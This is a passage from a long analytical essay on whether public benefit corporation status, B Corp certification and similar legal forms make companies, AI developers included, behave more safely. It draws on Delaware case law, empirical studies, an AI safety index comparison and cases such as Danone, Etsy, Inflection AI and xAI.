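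It is hard to tell whether a legal purpose makes companies behave differently from similar ordinary ones, because careful founders are more likely to choose the form. A PBC's good safety record may be due to its founders rather than its legal form. The most useful cases are those where a company gave up a substantial profit it had no prospect of recovering.

The camps also disagree about whether purposes last. Amoral drift predicts that a purpose will weaken as a company takes on more investors, lists its shares or receives a good offer. If supporters are right, a purpose in the charter should survive these events more often than unwritten values like those AND1 lost when its founders sold the company.

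The last question is whether a trust or non-profit given control over an AI company can keep that control after using it. If one blocked a profitable release and still had its powers a year later, that would be strong evidence for private guardians. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced such a test, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

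## Whether anyone enforces a stated purpose

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but no court published a ruling on whether a PBC's directors had done their duty until July 2026. In 2025, the legal scholar Michael Dorff noted in *A Strong First Step* a "complete absence of any reported judicial opinions" on the governance of benefit corporations in any state. The 2026 ruling came in a suit by shareholders whose complaint was financial. No American court appears to have ruled on a claim that directors neglected a public benefit.

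### The MPower case

MPower Financing is a Delaware PBC that lends to international students in the United States. In January 2025 it was short of cash, and its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of the month. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its shares. They offered $20 million in new money if they could also turn their old debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price they later raised to $2.25. A financing round in 2021 had valued the shares at $15.50. The deal would give the funds nearly 85% of the company.

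The board left the decision to three directors who had no stake in the deal. This committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and gave other investors nine days to make offers. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one. Investors with nearly 30% of the shares then sued. The deal would have cut their holding to about 6%.

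When the directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. Lawyers call this the Revlon duty, after a 1986 case. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) held that this duty does not apply to the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. Supporters of the form were right that a PBC's board does not have to sell to the highest bidder.

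Cook then dismissed the suit under § 365(b), which protects informed and disinterested decisions. The investors had conceded that the committee had no conflict of interest and had not been grossly negligent. They complained only that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal, which concerns one of the three interests that directors must balance. They later argued that the committee had not balanced the interests at all, because nothing in the record showed that it had. Cook replied that they had raised this too late and had no facts to support it. They had never used their right to inspect the company's books and records. A shareholder who suspects that a board ignored the public therefore has to find the evidence before suing.

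Under the last test in § 365(b), a decision fails if "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Cook read this as a test for waste, which in Delaware means that the company got essentially nothing for what it gave. That test is even easier for directors to pass than the wording suggests. In the earlier delay example, a company that released its product early would always get income in return. Even a release that earned $1 million and exposed outsiders to $2 billion in expected harm might not count as waste, though a judge would probably look hard at whether the directors had informed themselves.

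The ruling also protects people who deal with the board. The claim that the two funds had helped the directors breach their duties failed because § 365(b) treats the directors as having met those duties. An investor who pressed an AI developer to release a model early could presumably use the same defence.

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a PBC's board should have "significant protection and flexibility" if it is informed and disinterested and has a rational purpose. Simmerman helped design Anthropic's structure. But the case is weak evidence that the PBC form protects directors who would otherwise lose, because Cook wrote that he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim anyway under a 2025 change to Delaware law that also covers ordinary companies.

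Lawyers are already advising boards on how to use the decision. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, recommend that minutes and board papers show that directors considered each of the three interests. A board that follows this advice will at least have to discuss the people its products might harm. It will also be able to use the minutes to answer any shareholder who inspects them.

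### Why shareholders rarely sue

The lack of cases may be partly because few PBCs have many shareholders. Dorff counted only 14 publicly listed PBCs when he finished his 2024 book on the form. Delaware also requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares, which keeps small investors from suing, although the MPower plaintiffs owned about fifteen times that.

The better explanation is that a shareholder who wins a suit over the public benefit usually loses money. In the delay example, waiting costs shareholders $400 million. An investor with 2% of the company who persuaded a court to order the delay would lose $8 million, plus legal fees. Many states also bar damages against the company. MPower's investors, by contrast, sued to protect the value of their own shares. The first case was about price, as we would expect if shareholders decide whether to sue based on money.

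Deference to directors also discourages suits. Dorff points out that courts are as reluctant to intervene when a benefit corporation gives its purpose too little weight as when an ordinary company gives too much weight to goals other than profit. He also cites the legal scholar David Yosifon's argument that directors with this much freedom and protection may take more risks than ordinary directors. An AI developer's board could use its freedom to release models sooner as easily as to test them for longer.

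Dorff accepts that the statutes do little to force a company to pursue its purpose, but calls them "excellent reinforcement tools" for companies that sincerely want to. He argues that directors who take the balancing duty seriously will consider how each decision could harm society, and that employees and customers who share the purpose can press them to keep to it. Brett McDonnell, also a legal scholar, replies that companies will be less committed to their purpose if they are not held accountable for it. He would accept far fewer benefit corporations in return for stronger enforcement. McDonnell's argument is stronger on safety, because outsiders most need protection from insincere companies.

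Lawsuits may also be rare because most benefit corporations keep their promises. That is hard to check for most of their duties, but anyone can check whether they publish the reports the law requires.

### Missing reports

Most state laws require a benefit corporation to post its benefit report on its website or, if it has no website, to give a copy to anyone who asks. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), Murray looked in July 2014 for the reports of 123 companies in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia that had become benefit corporations by the end of 2012. Twenty-three had closed, merged or become inactive. He searched the websites of 76 of the others and contacted the remaining 24, which had no website. He contacted those 24 within a week so that companies would not hear about the study and rush to write a report.

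Only eight of the 100 active companies had a report, while Murray had expected between 30 and 60. Of the companies without a website, 22 did not reply and two admitted that they had never produced a report. Excluding the 22 that did not reply raises the rate only to about 10%.

Some of these companies may have misunderstood the law. One told Murray that it had not written a report because it had no revenue yet, but the law makes no exception for that. Murray's count is also old and dates from when the form was new, but later accounts are not much more encouraging. McGuire, in *Benefit Company label marred by confusion and lax reporting practices*, writes that few of Oregon's 1,536 benefit companies post their reports, and that nobody checks whether the posted ones are true. Dorff found in 2025 that most companies were still not complying and most states were still not enforcing the rule.

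Connor (2023), in *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation*, describes Minnesota as the only state that effectively enforces reporting. He summarises a study by David Lucas of Syracuse University, who used text-analysis software on every report filed in Minnesota from 2016 to 2022. Certified B Corps wrote the most extensive reports, followed by uncertified companies that mentioned B Lab and then by the rest, though a long report is not necessarily candid. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, looked at 1,530 companies and likewise found the good reports among firms that were certified or already focused on social responsibility. B Lab's certificate may encourage companies to report more, but companies with more to report are also more likely to seek it.

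Nobody outside the companies can produce a similar count for Delaware, because a Delaware PBC only has to send its statement to shareholders. Some, such as the software developer Veeva, publish a PBC report anyway. According to Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, many mature PBCs include theirs in a sustainability or impact report, often using general frameworks such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

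Such frameworks help readers track measures such as emissions or workforce make-up from year to year, but are much less useful for judging a single safety decision. To spot the failure in the delay example, a reader would need to know that the engineers had asked for more time, how much harm they expected and why the board overruled them. Neither Delaware's law nor the Model Legislation clearly requires a company to publish any of this. The Model Legislation does require companies to describe circumstances that hindered the public benefit, but the companies decide which ones to mention.

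A reader could detect a failure if the company reported missing one of its own measurable targets. If the target disappeared from the next report, a reader who compared the two reports would at least know what to ask about.

### Suing over false statements

Companies that sell shares to the public must also obey federal securities law, which lets investors sue for damages. Park (2025), in *Will Public Benefit Companies Commit Securities Fraud?*, found that investors had brought class actions against three of the 14 listed PBCs that Dorff counted.

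Zymergen, a biotechnology company, went public in April 2021 at a valuation of $5.2 billion. Less than four months later, it admitted that the market for its main product, a film for touch screens, was much smaller than it had told investors. Investors sued, and a judge let the case proceed under a rule that does not require them to prove intent. Zymergen also paid $30 million to settle a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator.

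AppHarvest grew tomatoes in a giant greenhouse in Kentucky. In May 2021 its president said the company had not had "any challenges with recruiting or staffing". That August it lowered its forecasts because of labour costs, and its share price fell 29%. Investors sued under a stricter rule, which requires them to show intent to deceive. The judge let the case proceed, partly because the investors alleged that managers had discussed the staffing problems in many meetings. In the third case, against the shoe company Allbirds, a judge dismissed the first complaint but allowed the investors to file another.

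These suits were about ordinary business matters such as sales, staffing and product quality, and none tested whether the company had balanced profit against its public benefit. Park's closest example of a suit over a social promise involves The Honest Company, which is not a PBC. The company told investors that it made "clean, sustainable, effective" products while customers were complaining about its diapers. A judge refused to dismiss the case as mere sales talk, though the ruling depended on whether the diapers attracted customers, as the company had said.

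Securities law punishes a false statement about safety more readily than an unsafe choice. Suppose the company in the delay example tells investors that it never releases a product before its engineers finish testing, and then releases one early. A court can compare the promise with what happened, without weighing $500 million in profit against $2 billion in harm. But if the company had warned investors that it might release products before testing was complete, the same release would not have misled them.

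Even a successful suit compensates only investors, for what they lost when the share price fell. The outsiders who bear $1.9 billion in uncompensated harm get nothing. If the early release goes well and the price rises, investors have no loss to claim, however reckless the decision was. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by making vaguer promises instead of testing more. Courts are also wary of these claims because, as Park explains in an earlier article, *ESG Securities Fraud*, judges fear liability would become too broad if it covered every statement about social and environmental risks.

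Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act, without owning shares, against a company that deceives its customers about safety. But the company's claim must be specific enough to be false, and "for the benefit of humanity" is not. Federal law also bans unfair practices, which can include unsafe conduct. To prove one, the commission must show substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh, so it would have to weigh harms against benefits much as a public benefit corporation's board does.

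Customers who sue on their own behalf may face another obstacle, because the model statute that Prince reproduces allows claims over a failure to pursue a public benefit only through a benefit enforcement suit. Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* has the same rule. In a state with this rule, a customer would have to argue that the company lied about its purpose, not just that it failed to pursue it.

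Contracts can deal with unsafe choices more directly. In the MPower deal, the two funds obtained an agreement that the company would not issue shares, borrow more, merge or replace managers without their written consent. A lender or large customer could make an AI developer promise to finish named tests before each release. In a dispute, a court would only have to decide whether the developer had done so. But people who did not sign a contract usually cannot enforce it, and a customer who wants the product quickly can waive the tests.

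### A case that would settle more

The most informative case would be a suit by a shareholder who had inspected a PBC's records and found that its directors approved a release without asking how much harm it might cause. If the court let the suit proceed, directors would know they could not ignore outsiders. Dismissal despite such records would leave the balancing duty close to unenforceable.

The court would also have to decide how closely to examine the directors' reasoning. Cook suggested that a stricter test, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, might apply when control of a PBC changes hands. Under that test, a judge would ask whether the directors' balance of the three interests fell outside the range of reasonableness. Cook did not suggest it for everyday decisions, so a product release would probably get the usual deference. The court might also have to clarify his remark that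 plaintiffs who call directors uninformed must address all three interests. Read literally, that remark could require a shareholder worried about safety to show that the board had also been careless about profit.

If shareholders instead sued over the $400 million they lost because a PBC's board openly put outsiders first, the case would test whether PBC status protects careful directors. Either suit is easier to bring against a PBC listed on a national stock exchange, because the plaintiffs never need to own more than $2 million of its stock.

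## Whether purpose companies behave differently

American courts have yet to enforce a company's public benefit, but a stated purpose could still change what companies do, as supporters of the benefit corporation expect. Researchers have looked for such changes at certified B Corps, public benefit corporations (PBCs) and ordinary companies whose directors gained more freedom from shareholders. They have mostly measured growth, investment and innovation, and have found little direct evidence about safety.

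### Careful companies are likelier to apply

B Lab UK's *Take 10* (2025) reports that British B Corps increased their turnover by 20% between 2024 and 2025 and their workforces by 11%, compared with 3% and 2% for all British small and medium-sized businesses. These figures do not show that certification helps companies grow, because B Corps were probably unusual companies before they applied. Employees own 14% of these B Corps, compared with less than 1% of British businesses, and certification does not require employee ownership.

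Companies with a label can have better safety records even if the label changes nothing, because careful companies may be more likely to get it. This is called the selection problem. In a hypothetical group of 200 food manufacturers, 100 careful companies each break safety rules twice in a decade, and 100 careless ones each break them ten times. Sixty of the careful companies and ten of the careless ones apply for and receive a label that has no effect on how any company behaves. The 70 companies with the label average about 3.1 violations a decade, and the 130 without it average about 7.5.

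A researcher can estimate the label's effect more accurately by following the same companies over time and comparing how much each group improves, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The companies with the label already averaged 3.1 violations before they had it. If tougher inspections then reduce every company's total by one, both groups improve equally, and the method correctly estimates the label's effect as zero. It can still mislead if companies apply for the label because they have already begun to improve, for instance under a new manager.

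### Growth after certification

Parker, Branzei and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of B Lab Certification on Firm Growth*, studied short-term growth. They compared companies that had just been certified with companies that were certified a year later, so every company in the study wanted the label and could earn it. They argued that certification takes so long that the exact date is largely a matter of chance. They also noted that certification places organisational burdens on a company while it is still going through the process.

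Researchers who made the same kind of comparison among European B Corps found that turnover grew faster around certification, but they found no significant effect on employment or total assets. In the United Kingdom, *Benefit corporation certification and financial performance* (2024) compared certified and uncertified companies before and after certification. The performance of certified companies with heavy debts declined relative to the others. This is plausible, because a company with large interest payments has less money for a relatively expensive certificate.

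Comparing early and late applicants deals with much of the selection problem, but a company that will certify next year may already be rewriting its policies to prepare, which would hide part of certification's effect. One year is also a short time for a change to show. These companies certified under B Lab's old points test, so the results may not apply to the new standards.

Even a clear effect on growth would be weak evidence of a change in conduct. A company might sell more because shoppers trust the logo, while treating its workers and neighbours as it did before.

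### Who invests in public benefit corporations

The studies of PBCs are also mostly about money. Critics feared that investors would avoid a company whose directors are allowed to put other interests ahead of theirs. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) examined investment by venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. It concluded that these funds were coming to accept PBCs as investments that could earn a reasonable return, though PBC status might be a secondary factor in their decisions. It also predicted that the money would go mainly to small, new companies for some time, a forecast that investment in Anthropic and OpenAI has since made out of date.

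This early study's main weakness was the lack of a comparison with ordinary start-ups. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) includes that comparison. Using records from Delaware's Division of Corporations, it counts more than 6,000 PBCs registered by the end of 2024. PBCs made up roughly 1% of the corporations formed in the state since 2013. New registrations peaked at about 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 in 2023.

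Of the start-ups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, against 5.6% of the others. The gap shrinks by about half, from 5.6 percentage points to 2.9, when Chen and Mezzanotti leave out companies that became PBCs after they were founded and compare start-ups founded in the same year. Adjusting for industry and home state makes little further difference, but those adjustments are rough because the researchers had to infer both from company names with a language model, which was right about the industry 72% of the time and the state 79%.

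Chen and Mezzanotti tested whether investors merely put up with PBC status because the best start-ups happen to choose it. They looked at companies that had both raised venture capital and converted to PBC status. Nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later. Venture funds can usually veto such a change, so they could have stopped conversions they disliked.

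Chen and Mezzanotti then used a change in the law to study why investors accept the PBC form. In a backlash against "ESG" (environmental, social and governance) investing, more than 20 states have restricted public investment funds from considering anything other than financial returns. Public pension funds supply over 30% of the money that venture funds raise. After a state adopted such a policy, the share of its start-ups that incorporated as PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%, and the share of venture deals that involved PBCs fell by the same amount, from an average of 1.2%.

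These policies did not change what a PBC is or how its directors must behave, so investors who liked the form only because it made companies more profitable would have had no reason to retreat. The results suggest instead that the form helps founders with a social aim find investors who share it. This also means that the form's popularity depends on the political mood.

Only one of Chen and Mezzanotti's tests concerns what PBCs do with the money. PBCs were more likely than other companies to file patents on environmental technology, but not more likely to file patents in general. This fits the idea that PBCs behave differently. However, a founder who already wants to invent a cleaner battery is also more likely to choose the form, and a patent does not by itself reduce emissions. Chen and Mezzanotti still consider it an open question whether PBCs deliver on their social promises.

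### When the law changes for everyone

A change in state law can avoid the selection problem because it applies to companies that did not choose it. One example is the constituency statutes, which let directors of ordinary companies consider people other than shareholders. States passed these statutes at different times, so economists can compare companies in states that had just passed one with companies elsewhere.

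*Impact of stakeholder orientation on innovation* (Flammer and Kacperczyk, 2016) found that companies obtained more patents after these laws passed, and that later inventors cited those patents more often. Citations per patent rose by at least 6.3%, according to MIT News. Kacperczyk's explanation is that people take more risks when they feel secure in their jobs, and that good ideas need time. *Stakeholder orientation and product market performance* (Lu and Wei, 2024) found that sales growth rose by 1.7% in companies in states with such laws, relative to companies in states without them. The effect was stronger in companies that rely heavily on labour.

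Supporters of stakeholder governance can fairly cite both results against the claim that it ruins businesses, but neither is evidence that it makes companies more cautious. If an AI developer's staff felt freer to take risks, they might invent better safety tests or build more powerful models sooner.

Nevada made a more drastic change in 2017. Its courts had often followed Delaware's in telling directors to put shareholders first, but Senate Bill 203 made clear that Nevada directors had no such duty and gave them more protection from shareholders' lawsuits. *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2026) compared listed companies incorporated in Nevada with other listed companies over the two years before the law and the two years after.

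The Nevada companies lost more than 4% of their value, measured by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Large companies lost more than twice as much as small ones. Directors missed more meetings, boards became less independent, and chief executives' pay rose relative to their peers'. The companies also made worse acquisitions. Their environmental and social performance got worse too, which matters most to anyone who hopes that freedom from shareholders will help outsiders.

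This is the sceptics' most direct evidence, because it concerns how companies treated people other than shareholders. It fits the argument that directors given more discretion will use it to benefit themselves. The 2022 study of constituency statutes that Joo cites found no gain for non-shareholders either.

But Nevada's law both freed directors from putting shareholders first and made them harder to sue. The harm may have come mainly from the lost accountability, and Bennett and colleagues advise lawmakers who want to broaden corporate purpose to strengthen accountability at the same time. Delaware's PBC statute does not follow that advice very closely, since it combines the balancing duty with strong legal protection for directors.

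Another reason not to apply the Nevada result directly to PBCs is that the Nevada law covered every company incorporated in the state, including those whose managers had no interest in a social purpose, while a PBC's founders and investors have chosen one. Chen and Mezzanotti use this difference to argue that the form may suit a minority of companies even if it would be bad for the typical one. They add that venture funds watch their companies closely, which may make up for weaker legal duties. But this attention helps safety only if the investors want the company to be careful.

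None of these laws created benefit corporations, so the studies measure the effects of related rules. A cleaner test would compare companies whose shareholders narrowly approved becoming a benefit corporation with companies whose shareholders narrowly rejected it, because the two groups would be much alike apart from their legal form. There have probably been too few close votes for anyone to do this yet.

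### Harm too rare to count

Turnover, patents and share prices change every year, so researchers can measure them in ordinary samples. Catastrophic accidents are so rare that even a large effect of a company's social purpose on them would be almost impossible to detect in such samples.

If becoming a benefit corporation cut an AI developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%, the benefit would be enormous. Yet over five years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe from two developers would be about 90% if they were ordinary companies and about 95% if they were benefit corporations. An observer could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether the legal form had worked.

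Even a much bigger sample would leave room for doubt. Over ten years, a hundred ordinary developers would cause about ten catastrophes and a hundred benefit corporations about five, but a difference of that size could well be due to chance. Nobody would want to run the experiment for long enough to be sure, because that would mean waiting for more catastrophes.

Researchers would learn more from events that precede accidents, such as skipped tests, security lapses and warnings that managers overruled. Companies seldom publish records of these events in a form that outsiders can compare. In AI, the nearest substitute is an expert rating of developers' safety practices.

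### AI developers compared by legal form

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, plans for handling severe risks and protection for whistleblowers. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026. The grades follow the American system, in which an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

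| Developer | Legal form | Overall grade | Score | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | C+ | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a non-profit | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | C | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | Ordinary company | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of an ordinary company | D- | 0.87 | D- |
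| xAI | Nevada benefit corporation until May 2024 | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | French company | F | 0.33 | F |

The two PBCs rank first and second, averaging 2.47 points, while the other seven developers average 0.93. If the ranking were random, two particular companies would take the top two places, in either order, once in 36 times. The pattern is therefore probably not pure chance, but two PBCs are far too few to separate the effect of legal form from everything else that sets these companies apart.

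Part of the comparison is also circular. One of the 37 indicators is the company's structure and mandate, so reviewers could reward a developer for being a PBC. Leaving out the governance area, which includes that indicator, and averaging the letter grades in the other five gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1 and Google DeepMind 2.0. The order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears. OpenAI, a PBC, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary listed company, have identical grades for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing.

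Openness affects the grades too. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company engaged with the institute's survey. The five developers that returned the survey have the five highest scores. An equally careful but more secretive company would score lower. Publishing more is good because it lets outsiders check a company's claims, but it does not guarantee a safer decision when a release is due.

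Anthropic and OpenAI may have higher grades partly because of selection, since people who worry about AI risk are more likely to choose an unusual legal structure. The trust at Anthropic and the non-profit foundation over OpenAI may also explain more of the higher grades than the public benefit corporation form does.

Changes over time would be more informative, but the index contains few of them. OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025. Its grade fell from C+ in the edition published that December to C in July 2026, while Google DeepMind stayed at C and Meta rose from D to D+. This does not show that becoming a PBC made OpenAI less safe, since a non-profit controlled the company before the change and still does. The grades of Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek also fell over the same period.

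xAI might have made a good test because it gave up the form. However, the institute published its first index in November 2024, six months after xAI had dropped its status, so there is no earlier grade to compare with today's F.

The grades are also low in absolute terms. No developer scored above D+ for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI, and both PBCs received that grade. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Two of the four are PBCs. Keeping such a promise could cost a company a great deal of money, so keeping it is better evidence of a strong purpose than publishing a policy. Some of the four justified the change by pointing to what competitors might do, a pressure that is much the same whatever a company's legal form.

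## Whether a purpose survives a sale, a stock listing or a change of owner

A safety grade describes a company under its present owners and managers, who can change quickly after a sale, a stock listing or a bad year. AND1's founders learned this when they sold their clothing company in 2005. Delaware law now allows the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to turn down a high bid to protect its stated purpose, but does not require them to. Shareholders with enough votes can also remove the purpose.

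### The duty to get the best price

The Revlon rule comes from a fight to take over the cosmetics company Revlon. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* identifies the bidder as Pantry Pride, a supermarket chain led by Ronald Perelman. Revlon's directors preferred a buyout firm, Forstmann Little, and gave it an option to buy two divisions cheaply if someone else won. They did so partly because Forstmann had promised to support the price of Revlon's notes, whose holders were threatening to sue. In 1986 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the arrangement. The court held that once a sale was inevitable, the directors had to get stockholders the best price and could not favour noteholders at stockholders' expense.

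Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend spending on safety by arguing that shareholders will eventually gain from it. That argument fails when the company is sold for cash, because the shareholders give up their shares before any gain arrives.

Suppose two bidders want to buy the company from the earlier delay example, which has a billion shares. One offers 30 cents a share above the market price and plans to release the product at once. The other offers 10 cents above and would let the engineers finish their tests. The higher bid is worth $200 million more to shareholders but would leave outsiders with $1.9 billion of uncompensated harm. An ordinary board that has decided to sell must take the higher bid. A PBC's board may accept the lower one, and will do so if it gives each dollar of harm to outsiders as much weight as more than about 11 cents of gain to shareholders.

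The 2026 ruling on MPower, the student lender, confirmed that a PBC's directors have this choice. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests that bidders for a PBC can now compete on more than price. It also warns against reading too much into the case, because the plaintiffs had conceded a great deal, an appeal court may disagree, and the judge did not consider what duties a controlling shareholder might owe.

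MPower's case also shows that freedom from the Revlon rule does not necessarily protect a purpose. Its chief executive and lawyers had recommended a shareholder vote on the rescue deal, but the board never held one. The deal gave the two lenders seven board seats and the option to take about 85% of the shares. With that many votes and a cooperative board, they could later turn MPower into an ordinary company.

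Nevada's statute addresses takeovers more directly than Delaware's. Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* requires a benefit corporation's directors to consider whether its interests "may be best served by control of the benefit corporation remaining unchanged". They may also consider a bidder's past conduct and intentions. A director who distrusted a buyer's safety record could therefore cite a provision written for that situation.

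### What a benefit charter might have changed at Twitter

In April 2022 Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, about $44 billion in all. The board adopted a poison pill the next day but accepted the offer ten days later. Musk tried to back out that summer, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. He completed it in October.

Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, argues in the Associated Press report carried by ABC News that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept such a high offer, even if they distrusted Musk. This slightly overstates an ordinary board's legal duty. The Revlon rule applies once directors decide to sell control, and Delaware courts have let boards refuse an unwelcome offer they sincerely believed was too low. Twitter's board could therefore have refused if it believed the company was worth more than $54.20 a share, but it could not easily have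 refused out of distrust of Musk, for much the same reason that the craigslist directors lost their case. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board could have given that distrust openly as its reason.

Even so, the directors might only have delayed the sale. Twitter's shareholders approved it in September 2022 by an overwhelming majority, and shareholders who want to sell can elect a board that will let them. Engadget quotes an OpenAI insider who expected PBC status to give the company "even more flexibility" to reject a buyer. That flexibility helps most when the people who elect the board also want the company to stay independent.

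### Etsy and Danone under pressure from investors

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, was a Certified B Corp when it listed on Nasdaq in April 2015 at $16 a share. Two years later it was losing money and its shares traded below their listing price. An activist investment fund with a small stake publicly demanded changes in May 2017. Etsy replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and within two months announced plans to cut more than a fifth of its staff.

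Etsy also faced a deadline from B Lab, which required certified companies incorporated in Delaware to become PBCs. At the time, converting required the votes of two-thirds of the shares, and no large listed company had yet tried it. In November 2017, under its new chief executive, Josh Silverman, Etsy said it would give up its certification instead.

The episode is a fair test of B Corp certification, which did not outlast the first serious pressure from the stock market. It is weaker evidence about the legal form, because Etsy never became a public benefit corporation (PBC). PBC status would not have stopped the board from replacing Dickerson or cutting jobs, though the new managers would have needed a shareholder vote to drop it.

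Danone, the French food group, did have a purpose in its articles. In June 2020 shareholders cast more than 99% of their votes in favour of making it a *société à mission*. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, told them that they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman, the economist best known for arguing that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

Danone's sales suffered in the pandemic, and its share price lagged behind those of Nestlé and Unilever. In November 2020 Faber announced a reorganisation that would cut up to 2,000 jobs. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, then campaigned for new leadership, and the board removed Faber from both posts in March 2021, nine months after the vote.

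Danone kept the mission in its articles, and French law would have required a two-thirds vote to remove it. But the investors could oppose Faber without removing the mission. Bluebell complained that he had not struck the right balance between shareholders' returns and sustainability, an objection that someone who supported the mission could also make. The mission committee could monitor Danone's social objectives but had no say over who ran the company.

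Danone was performing worse than its rivals, so Faber's removal does not prove that investors punished him for the mission. It does show why directors might hesitate to make a costly safety decision. A chief executive who delays a product for safety will have worse results that year, and a purpose in the articles does not protect their job.

### Veeva and the other listed companies

Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, went in the opposite direction from Etsy. It had been an ordinary listed company since 2013 and became a PBC in February 2021, after Delaware dropped the two-thirds vote requirement that Etsy would have had to meet. About 99% of the votes cast were in favour. Some shares carried ten votes each, and the founders and early investors held many of these, but with a margin that large, most outside investors must have voted in favour too.

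No crisis or activist forced Veeva to choose between its purpose and its profits. Its stated benefit is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs where it operates. A company that sells productivity software would pursue the first goal anyway, so investors gave up little by voting for the conversion. Veeva shows that a large listed company can become a benefit corporation, but not that its shareholders would keep that status if the purpose reduced profits.

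Listed PBCs remain rare. Sherwood News, citing a book on the form, reported that about 15 of the more than 10,000 PBCs in the United States were publicly traded, including the eyewear company Warby Parker, the shoe company Allbirds and the insurer Lemonade. In 2017, the university operator Laureate Education became the first PBC to list. The biotechnology company United Therapeutics converted to a PBC a few months after Veeva did. All the listed PBCs that the Associated Press named before Anthropic's offering were much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

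Two of the companies that investors sued over false statements are no longer listed on the stock market. Ginkgo Bioworks bought Zymergen in 2022, and AppHarvest filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Both businesses failed, which also ended their social purposes. It is harder to count the PBCs that have deliberately dropped PBC status, because a private company's change may be visible only to someone who orders its latest charter from the state.

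### Inflection AI and the people who left

Inflection AI was a PBC that made a chatbot called Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in 2022, and the next year it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. Pi attracted far fewer users than ChatGPT, and the company would have needed much more money to keep training competitive models.

In March 2024 Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, and most of the roughly 70 employees followed. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models, and the investors made a modest profit. Inflection stayed in business under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to companies.

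Microsoft did not acquire a controlling stake in Inflection, and Inflection did not have to amend its certificate or give up PBC status. Its stated purpose was still in force the following week, but most of the people who might have pursued it now worked for an ordinary company. Britain's competition authority still treated the deal as a merger. It had no reason to consider what would happen to the public benefit, and it cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition.

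A stricter statute might not have helped. Nevada requires a two-thirds vote of every class of shares before a benefit corporation disposes of "all or substantially all" of its property outside the ordinary course of business. But employees are not property, and Inflection could still use the technology it had licensed to Microsoft. This is a serious gap for AI developers, whose value lies largely in their researchers and the computing power those researchers can use. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to make the same move to Microsoft in November 2023.

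Inflection's directors may still have made the right choice. If the alternative was to run out of money, the deal kept the company in business and repaid its investors. The case shows that a purpose in a charter can do little once the founders and the largest supplier of computing power have agreed on a different plan.

### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as an ordinary Nevada corporation, and it became a benefit corporation the following month. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups 'Benefiting Humanity'* quoted the purpose in its filing, which was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The quoted purpose did not mention AI or safety. Its wording comes from Nevada's statute, which gives every benefit corporation the same general purpose.

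The press did not notice the filing until December 2023. Nevada law only requires xAI to measure itself against a standard written by an outside body. The Decoder wrongly reported that the law required an outsider to assess the company's impact every year, which would have been a real check.

In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again and ended its benefit corporation status. It announced a $6 billion funding round the same month, but no public evidence shows that investors asked for the change.

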